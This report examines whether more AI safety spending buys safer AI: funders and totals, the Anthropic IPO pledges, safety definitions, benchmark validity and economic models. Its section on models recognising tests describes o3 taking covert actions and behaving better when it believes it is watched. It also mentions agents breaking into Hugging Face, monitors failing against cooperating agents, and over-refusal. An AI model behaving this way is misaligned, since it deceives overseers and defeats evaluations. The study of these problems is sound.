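# Can Money Buy AI Safety? What Links Research Spending to Safety Outcomes

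## Who pays for AI safety research, and what the question is

AI safety research is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The term can also cover fairness, privacy and the effect of chatbots on children, but the philanthropists who built up the field use it mainly for work on severe harm from advanced systems. Some researchers test whether a model would help a user build a weapon. Others study the inner workings of models, or work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. They work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models.

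Spending on AI safety research has grown for a decade, and the stock-market listings of AI companies may soon bring in far more. The question is whether doubling that spending would make AI safer, and how anyone would know. Grant totals are not enough to answer it, because they don't measure the money's effects, and people in the field disagree even about which effects count as safety. But it helps to know how much money there is and what a grant can be said to buy.

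### What one grant buys

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the breach.

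The $36 million is the input. An output is something the research directly produces, here the analysis of the breach and any papers, tools and trained staff the grant pays for. An outcome is a change in the safety of AI systems or their use. If OpenAI's engineers read Redwood's analysis and then ran their agents in a way that made another break-in less likely, that would be an outcome. If they ignored it, the same output would have led to no outcome. Smith's article establishes the input and one output, which is about as much as anyone could establish within weeks of the event.

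The grant's contribution also depends on how OpenAI's review would have differed without the money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is well placed to know, though he also runs the organisation whose grants he is judging. Even if he is right, his claim is about philanthropy in general. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has also given money to Redwood, so Redwood would not necessarily have closed if Coefficient had said no. It might have shrunk, or found the money elsewhere some months later. OpenAI would also still have had its other outside analyst. The grant may well have made a large difference to the review, but Berger's remark isn't enough to establish that.

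A funder choosing the next grant must also consider that the next dollar may buy less safety than the last one did. Write S(x) for the amount of safety that x dollars a year buy. The average return is S(x)/x, and the marginal return is the slope of S at x, or the extra safety from one more dollar. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the first $100 million a year buys ten units of safety and the second $100 million buys two. After the doubling, the average return is 0.06 units per million dollars, but the second $100 million has returned only 0.02 per million. The second $100 million could instead buy more than the first, if a small field cannot afford the experiments that matter most. In either case, the answer to the doubling question is S(2x) − S(x), and a donor who cites Redwood's record as a reason to double the budget is assuming that the next $36 million will fund another organization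 with a comparable record.

### The present funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). More than $200 million of that came from other donors, Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy. Those sums cover global health, farm animals and many other causes. As Open Philanthropy, it put roughly 12 percent of its giving into AI safety, about $336 million out of $2.8 billion. Applying that percentage to current totals would be a guess, and the public grants database does not list every grant.

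The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give, so money it counts may also be included in another funder's total. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the newest of the large funders.

Governments also pay for AI safety research. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which later became the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models. In the United States, the National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of that, so adding the two funders' totals counts that money twice.

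| Funder | Latest total | What the figure includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | On track for $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith | Grants to all causes | A split between safety and the rest |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026, with about $130 million granted by the summer | Life sciences, economic impact, communities and "AI resilience" | OpenAI's own safety staff and computing |
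| Longview Philanthropy | $266 million from 2018 to June 2026, of which $177 million came in the last six months | AI grants from its own funds and from the donors it advises | Its giving to other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30–40 million in a typical recent year | About 100 grants, most of them on extreme risk from AI | Tallinn's investments and other gifts |
| UK government | £100 million, announced in April 2023 | The taskforce's starting money, part of it for policy and coordination | The institute's later budgets |
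| Frontier developers | No published total | | |

The empty row, for frontier developers' own spending, may be the largest. These companies employ many of the field's best-known researchers and own the computers on which much of the work has to run, but they mostly do not disclose what they spend on safety. A rough estimate for 2023 assumes safety teams of between five and forty people at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture, and doubles their salaries to allow for overheads. This gives a total of about $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate probably undercounts computing costs, and it is badly out of date, since it counts 164 employees at Anthropic, which now has about 5,300. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that when Anthropic announced a new charitable fund in October 2026,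 it said that its safety and interpretability research would continue inside the company. The cost of this research will therefore stay on the company's books, where outsiders cannot easily see it.

Venture investors also pay for safety research when they back firms that present safety as their purpose. Conjecture, for example, raised $25 million. Anthropic began the same way in 2021, when researchers left OpenAI over worries about safety and raised hundreds of millions of dollars. An investment in such a company pays for both safety researchers and the training of more powerful models, and there is no agreed way to divide it between them.

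### Why the totals disagree

The amounts spent in 2023 are fairly well known. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, about $4 million. Academic and government research grants added perhaps $11 million. Including the $32 million estimate for the companies, the total is a little over $120 million. This covers work on extreme risks from advanced AI but not work on fairness, privacy or disinformation. Some of the money is counted twice, since Open Philanthropy was a large donor to the Long-Term Future Fund.

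Fortune (2025) reported a far larger figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture and a critic of the field, who found that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or mitigate "existential risk" from AI. Her total exceeds the sum for 2023 mostly because it covers many years and includes groups that campaign for regulation or a moratorium as well as those that do research. A single donation can also change such a total substantially. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and grantmaking nonprofit, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million at the time, several times what the whole field spent in 2023.

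The larger figure has become part of a political dispute. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Mapping the wealth behind a network may be appropriate for that dispute, but answering the doubling question requires starting from the amount that researchers spend in a year. The nearest recent figure is $0.22 billion for philanthropic funding in 2025, which *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses as its baseline for what it calls strict AI safety. That figure comes from a forum post rather than an audited source, and it excludes the developers' own budgets.

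### The expected inflow

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, and about $1.1 trillion without them, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The offering and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Almost all of that went to the company for its business. The founders sold about 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

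The possible charitable money is in the shares the co-founders kept. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the Associated Press, in a story carried by KSL, valued the pledged shares at $112 billion at the listing price. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder, which would have made the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. Its value therefore rose more than fivefold in ten months with no new pledges. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day of trading, which added some $19 billion on paper. Prices can fall just as fast. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, prospective buyers thought up to $2 trillion was a fair valuation in early October, but by November some were considering $1.1 trillion.

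Much of this stock cannot yet fund grants. Many Anthropic employees, whose gifts the company matches with shares, cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until the spring of 2027. The founders' pledge is not legally binding. Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee matching together bring the total for public purposes to roughly 20 percent of the company. Anthropic has not yet explained how it will govern the fund. The use it has named so far is help with AI's effects on the labour market.

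The OpenAI Foundation has a larger holding still, a 26 percent stake in OpenAI. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, and Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, values it at about $220 billion. The lower figure looks out of date, because it implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion and the company has reportedly been seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience together. Even the resilience part covers more than AI safety research in the narrow sense, since it includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models.

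Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, also made the most quoted projection, that AI wealth would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) rightly treats the "$40-ish billion" that Berger mentioned to Smith as the same kind of modelled number, not a commitment. Estimates in circulation range from $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Berger made his figure conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and OpenAI may not do so until 2027 or later.

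The weak point in the projection is the assumption that a tenth of the money will be given away each year. By Ransohoff's valuation, the OpenAI Foundation holds well over half of the $370 billion, and it plans to give $1 billion in 2026, less than 0.5% of its stake. To match the projection, it would have to give about $22 billion a year. It could do so once the shares are easy to sell, but nothing obliges it to spend at that rate.

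These sums may go to any cause the donors favour, not only AI safety, and other fields are already asking for a share. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) proposes spending the new money on vaccination and on care for mothers and newborns. In July, Fortune (2026) described a campaign for farm animals that raised $2.3 million, partly through a matching offer, while its organisers held dinners at AI companies. The share that will go to AI safety is unknown. PierreChuzeville's model has annual funding for strict AI safety rising from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but he calls it a scenario rather than a forecast, and the jump follows from his assumptions about when the shares can be sold and how donors divide their giving. His model values the founders' pool at $78.3 billion, well below the $112 billion of the listing. Whether the field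 could use such sums well is a separate question. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* starts from the premise that philanthropy in general will receive more money than it can absorb.

Stan points out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. A crash in their value would cut the budgets of the people who examine them. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, but by November the exchange was bankrupt and the fund had closed.

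### Safety money beside AI spending

The research firm Gartner projects that worldwide spending on AI will reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, according to LiveMint's *Who's really making money from the AI boom?* Data centres and chips are only part of that total. Anthropic's spending gives a better sense of the scale of the infrastructure. Its computing bill was almost $9 billion between January and June 2026, or about $50 million a day, and it has committed to nearly $900 billion more, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*. The $0.22 billion of safety philanthropy in 2025 would pay for between four and five days of computing at $50 million a day.

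A ratio like this shows that the field is small and that doubling its funding would cost little compared with what the industry spends. It does not measure the slope of S, so it does not prove that safety research is underfunded, as some people think it does. A field can be tiny and still be short of good projects. Some of Anthropic's $9 billion also presumably went on safety experiments that no philanthropic total includes.

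## What counts as safety and how well it can be measured

The curve S(x) relates dollars spent to safety. Spending is fairly easy to measure, but measuring safety requires deciding which harms count and then finding something observable that changes when those harms become less likely. People in the field disagree about which harms to include, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory measure.

### Definitions of AI safety

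The term "AI safety" has at least three uses. The philanthropists use it for work on severe harm from advanced systems, including an engineered pandemic and an AI that its developers can no longer control. Companies with a product to sell often use it to mean that the present model works reliably and doesn't help criminals. The widest use also includes social harm, such as biased lending and misinformation.

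In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest use of the term. Their Safety Conception counts a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. They contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, which covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, which covers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Their definition still excludes research with a different aim, such as research on whether a company's power over AI is legitimate.

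They also argue that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training text, so a definition of safety that includes research on bomb instructions but excludes research on hate speech splits a single problem.

The other part is practical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine one research community that ranks every project by the harm it can expect to prevent, and another that considers only projects meant to prevent catastrophes. The first should do at least as well, because it can still choose the catastrophe projects whenever they rank highest. That seems right, but it assumes the community can measure expected harm prevented, and funders lack such a measure. Without it, a funder may have to specialise in one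 category of harm, in which case the choice of category does matter.

Published safety research also covers more than catastrophic risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, selected from 2,666 in two academic databases and 117 more found by following citations. It sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when some of the training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on existential risk from superintelligent AI. The review probably understates the share of work on catastrophe, because its search ended on 1 November 2023, took in few preprints and left out the online forums where much of that work appears. It also searched for any word beginning with "robust", which would bring in many papers on noisy data.

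Funders who define safety differently can agree on every fact and still report different success rates. Imagine three grants of equal size. The first produces an image classifier that copes with mislabelled training data. The second leads a bank to remove a racial gap from its automated loan decisions. The third shows that a common way of monitoring AI agents fails when the agents cooperate. A funder with the widest definition would point to the bank, because people are better off. A funder concerned with product reliability would probably prefer the classifier. A funder concerned with catastrophe would give the bank no credit and might regard the monitoring result as the only success, even though no company has acted on it and it has not yet reduced any harm.

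Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that researchers can assess work on existing systems much more easily than work on systems nobody has built. A funder who counts an experiment on today's models towards preventing a future catastrophe must also assume that the lesson will carry over to later systems. A method of supervising models that only write text, for example, might fail on a different kind of model. If two teams ran nearly the same experiment, a funder focused on catastrophic risk might support only the team that stated this assumption, even though stating it doesn't improve the experiment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore advise AI safety funders to be open to work that doesn't present itself as reducing catastrophic risk. A funder focused on that risk could accept their point about framing and still ask for evidence that the lesson will carry over.

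### The outcome that nobody can observe

Researchers in medicine or road safety can count deaths before and after a change. It is harder to tell whether funding has prevented an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe might not have happened anyway, for any of many reasons.

Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that a safety research programme had worked, even if it had halved the risk. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and that the programme would cut it to 0.5 percent if it worked. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 percent, if the programme failed, and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1 percent, if it worked. That outcome is therefore only 1.05 times as likely if the programme worked as if it failed. Someone who began with even odds on the programme would end the decade 51.3 percent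 confident that it had worked.

Funders therefore rely on proxy measures: scores on safety benchmarks, developers' ratings of their own models, outside scorecards and counts of incidents. Each can be observed, but using it requires an assumption about how it relates to the harm the funder cares about. Researchers have examined that assumption most closely for benchmarks.

### Separating safety from capability

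A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow a model's general capability. If they follow it closely, a company can raise its safety score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

The method starts with capability. Ren and colleagues collected results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and arranged them in a table B with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most.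 If PC₁ is that set of weights, the capability score of model i is

Capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

which is the weighted sum of the model's twelve rescaled results. Among 26 chat models, this single number captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the whole table. The large model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next they scored the models on the safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer. For each benchmark they computed the Spearman correlation between safety and capability scores, which measures how closely the models' rankings on the two match. Identical rankings give 100 percent, unrelated rankings about zero, and exactly opposite rankings −100 percent. They got similar results when they replaced the capability score with the computing power used in training, for the 21 chat models where they had an estimate.

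| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer social stereotypes | 28.5% |
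| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the benchmarks in the top four rows of the table look like more capability tests. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability, and they used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the individual figures are out of date.

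Sometimes a safety score rewards accuracy because of its formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the sum of the calibration error and the average of p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 95 percent sure and right 95 percent of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475. The second model scores better on a measure meant to test honesty about uncertainty only because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1 percent.

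A model's safety score on WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, tends to fall as capability rises. This correlation is almost as strong as the positive one for QuALITY. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP not prone to safetywashing, which is reasonable from a funder's point of view. If the score rises even though capability pushes it down, something other than capability must have raised it. But because the score still depends on capability, a drop may mean only that the new model knows more biology.

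A high correlation makes a rising score weaker evidence that a research programme succeeded, because larger models may avoid misconceptions without any help from safety researchers. Users still benefit from that improvement, and the correlation does not prove that safety research achieved nothing.

### What a ten-point gain shows

Suppose a safety score rises from 70 to 80 percent between two generations of a model. An analyst uses earlier models to fit the line

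safety = a + b × capability

and multiplies the slope b by the new model's gain in capability. The result is 8 points. Capability alone would have taken the score to 78, which leaves 2 points unexplained.

Those 2 points may be noise rather than an effect of safety research. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions and the two models make independent errors, the 95 percent margin of error on the rise is about 3.8 points either way, not counting uncertainty about the slope. Both models answer the same questions, which usually narrows the margin, but perhaps not to less than 2 points. The 2 points could also come from the developer training the new model on material that resembles the test.

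Safety research could account for some of the other 8 points. The analyst estimated b from models that had already gone through safety training. If the developers of the most capable models also did the most safety work, the analyst's estimate counts the effect of that work as an effect of capability. Some safety techniques also raise capability. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, grew partly out of alignment research and made chatbots much more useful. Safety research added 5 points if 3 of the 8 came from such work and the leftover 2 were real and due to research, but it added none if the 2 were noise and capability explains all 8.

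Training the same model twice, with and without a new technique, would give a much better estimate of the technique's effect. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant as an existing norm, but warn that researchers tend to stop following it once a benchmark becomes popular. Even a careful comparison wouldn't show how much of the effect to credit to the funder, since someone else might have developed the technique without the grant.

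### Do safety tests measure what their names suggest?

Removing capability from a score helps only if what remains measures safety. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Language technology researchers had already stressed the value of construct validity before *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed problems with it across 445 language model benchmarks. Two of the standard checks are that tests of the same thing should agree with one another (convergent validity) and that they should agree less with tests of different things (discriminant validity).

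*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted these checks and applied them to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, but dropped eight benchmarks whose scores were too close together or too sensitive to formatting. Capability tests with the same label mostly ranked the models alike, while safety tests with the same label often did not. Among benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Some benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, which supports the 2024 finding on a newer and larger set of models. The results held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

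In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. Scoring format was also related to results. In a regression across pairs of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138).

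Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement does not make every one of these tests bad. Safety may have several parts, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports this. Across 134 models, a single underlying factor explained 47 percent of the variation in eight safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77 percent. One factor was strictness of refusal, with tests of refusing harmful requests at one end and a test of answering harmless ones at the other. A second factor, which included TruthfulQA, was nearly independent of it. If safety has several parts, S(x) has no single vertical axis until someone decides how much weight to give each part. Yu and colleagues (*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 2026) call such tests normative because the designer has to judge what counts as harm. They add that safety also depends on users and settings. For example,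 the knowledge that helps a model tutor a chemistry student can also help a poisoner.

Tests for AI agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions, have similar difficulties. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that program scores 0.690, which is better than five of the 21 models that produced valid answers. Another of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, counts a model as safe if it attempts a harmful task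 and fails. The best of the 18 models scored on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that correctly labelled only 4 percent of the safe records in R-Judge.

Two tests of willingness to help with harm did largely agree in the same study. After an adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, although the plausible range was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Models with similar knowledge but different developers also had different safety scores. The developers' safety work may be part of the reason, but the data can't separate its effect from other differences between companies' models. The study also shows how small samples can mislead. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 18.

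### Models that recognise tests

All these studies assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, published a joint experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

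That is an apparent thirtyfold improvement from a safety technique, on a measure much closer to the catastrophes that funders worry about than a quiz on misconceptions. But Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognizing tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not.

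A made-up case shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 percent, although the rate for users will be 10 percent. If the next model recognises 95 percent of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 percent and users will be no safer. More capable models may well be better at spotting tests, and if so, their scores could improve even if their behaviour in real use does not.

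### Developers' ratings, scorecards and incident counts

Developers combine test results with their own judgement to rate the models they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a 24 July report on the company's pre-release tests, relies on a comparison with Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already judged "very low". Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and saw no new concerning alignment properties. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the rating with its qualification: very low, "but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

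Anthropic has kept rating the risk from its models "very low" as that risk has risen, so a funder who followed only the rating would see no change. In its assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, again gives a rating of very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

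A change in Anthropic's risk rating also wouldn't show what safety spending had done. If a later model moved from "very low" to "low", the cause might be greater capability, wider use inside the company, weaker safeguards or better tests that found problems the old ones missed. In the last case, successful safety research would have made the rating worse. The labels have no numerical scale, so nobody can calculate the difference in risk between them, and Anthropic doesn't publish how much it spent on safety for each model. The rating also depends on the tests being informative. Anthropic said it did not believe Opus 4.6 was capable enough of deception to invalidate the evidence. The company has a commercial interest in a low rating, but it publishes its reasoning, so outsiders can dispute it.

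Outside scorecards avoid relying on companies to assess themselves. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic got a B+ on the ten indicators for information sharing, but no company did better than D+ on the four for existential safety, the area closest to what funders concerned about catastrophe want. A company could probably raise its overall grade by publishing more documents about its models without changing the models.

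Changes in the grades are also hard to interpret. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, yet the reviewers listed it among four companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can still rise if it improves on other indicators or its rivals get worse. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The index is more useful for showing what companies have promised and disclosed, which a funder of policy work might reasonably want to change.

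Incident counts come closer to measuring real harm, but they depend on how much people use AI and how carefully they look for problems. If recorded incidents rise from 100 to 150 a year while use triples, the rate per use has halved. If a grant pays for better monitoring, the count may go up because the grant worked. Some incidents are also hard to count, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was one event but involved a swarm of agents. And a catastrophe may not resemble the smaller incidents before it, so a drop in chatbot errors would be weak evidence that the risk of an engineered pandemic had fallen.

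### What a funder gets by paying for a score

Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing. If grantmakers pay for safety work, researchers have a reason to present capability work as safety work. This can happen without dishonesty. A team that can raise TruthfulQA scores either by studying deception for three years or by switching to a larger model will be under pressure to switch, particularly if its grant is up for renewal. A funder who rewards refusal of harmful requests may also get models that refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal. In both cases, the report to the donor will show a success because the score improved, even though the grant paid for a proxy rather than for safety itself.

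One reply is that sciences often advance before scientists agree on measures. People built and improved thermometers long before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature, and if they had waited for the theory, it might never have come. On this view, requiring valid safety measures today would leave too little funding for the research that could produce them.

The reply supports exploratory research, including research on measurement, better than it supports the claim that more spending has made AI safer. Early thermometers had different scales, but two reasonably good ones would usually rank two baths in the same order, and anyone could check by putting a hand in the water. Safety benchmarks with the same label often rank two models differently. Some harms can be checked directly. Testers can try to jailbreak a model, and a bank can examine its loan decisions, so work on those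 problems can improve by trial and error without an agreed theory of safety. Work on a catastrophe from future systems has no such check. A funder may still have good reasons to pay for that research, but can't cite a rising score as evidence that it worked.

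## Economic models and estimates of the risk reduced per dollar

Economists who ask how much to spend on AI safety assume a formula for how the probability of one outcome, usually human extinction, falls as spending rises. They use this formula in place of S(x), the curve that nobody can draw from benchmarks or scorecards.

### Why the recommended sums are so large

Let R(x) be the probability of catastrophe when society spends x dollars on preventing it, and let V be the value in dollars of avoiding the catastrophe for certain. The net benefit of spending x is

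V × [R(0) − R(x)] − x

and spending is worth increasing until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. The calculation needs a baseline risk R(0), a value V and the slope of R. Economists can take the first from surveys of experts, and they have decades of government practice to draw on for the second. For the slope they have nothing comparable.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. If 100 people each face a 1 percent chance of death, one of them will die on average, so removing the danger is worth $10 million to the group, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP per person. If all 340 million or so Americans face the same 1 percent risk, removing it is worth about $34 trillion.

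This arithmetic leaves out everyone not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions.

But the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the money removes a tenth of the risk, the benefit is $10,000 per person.

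### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption and safety while a one-time risk of extinction approaches. The person enjoys consumption c now, survives with probability 1 − δ(x), and then has a future worth V. The best level of safety spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

where u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption and β discounts the future. In words, the last dollar spent on safety should do as much good as the last dollar consumed. Rearranging gives

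s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If a life is worth $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

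Jones calls an elasticity of at least 0.01 plausible but doesn't derive it from data. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over that number in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* He admired the paper's boldness and thought the question too important to drop for lack of data. But he noted that the costs of protection were well defined in the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of.

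For the full model Jones replaces the single elasticity with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The starting risk is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that money could remove. α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on reducing it. In his baseline, the starting risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and the danger arrives after ten years.

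| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

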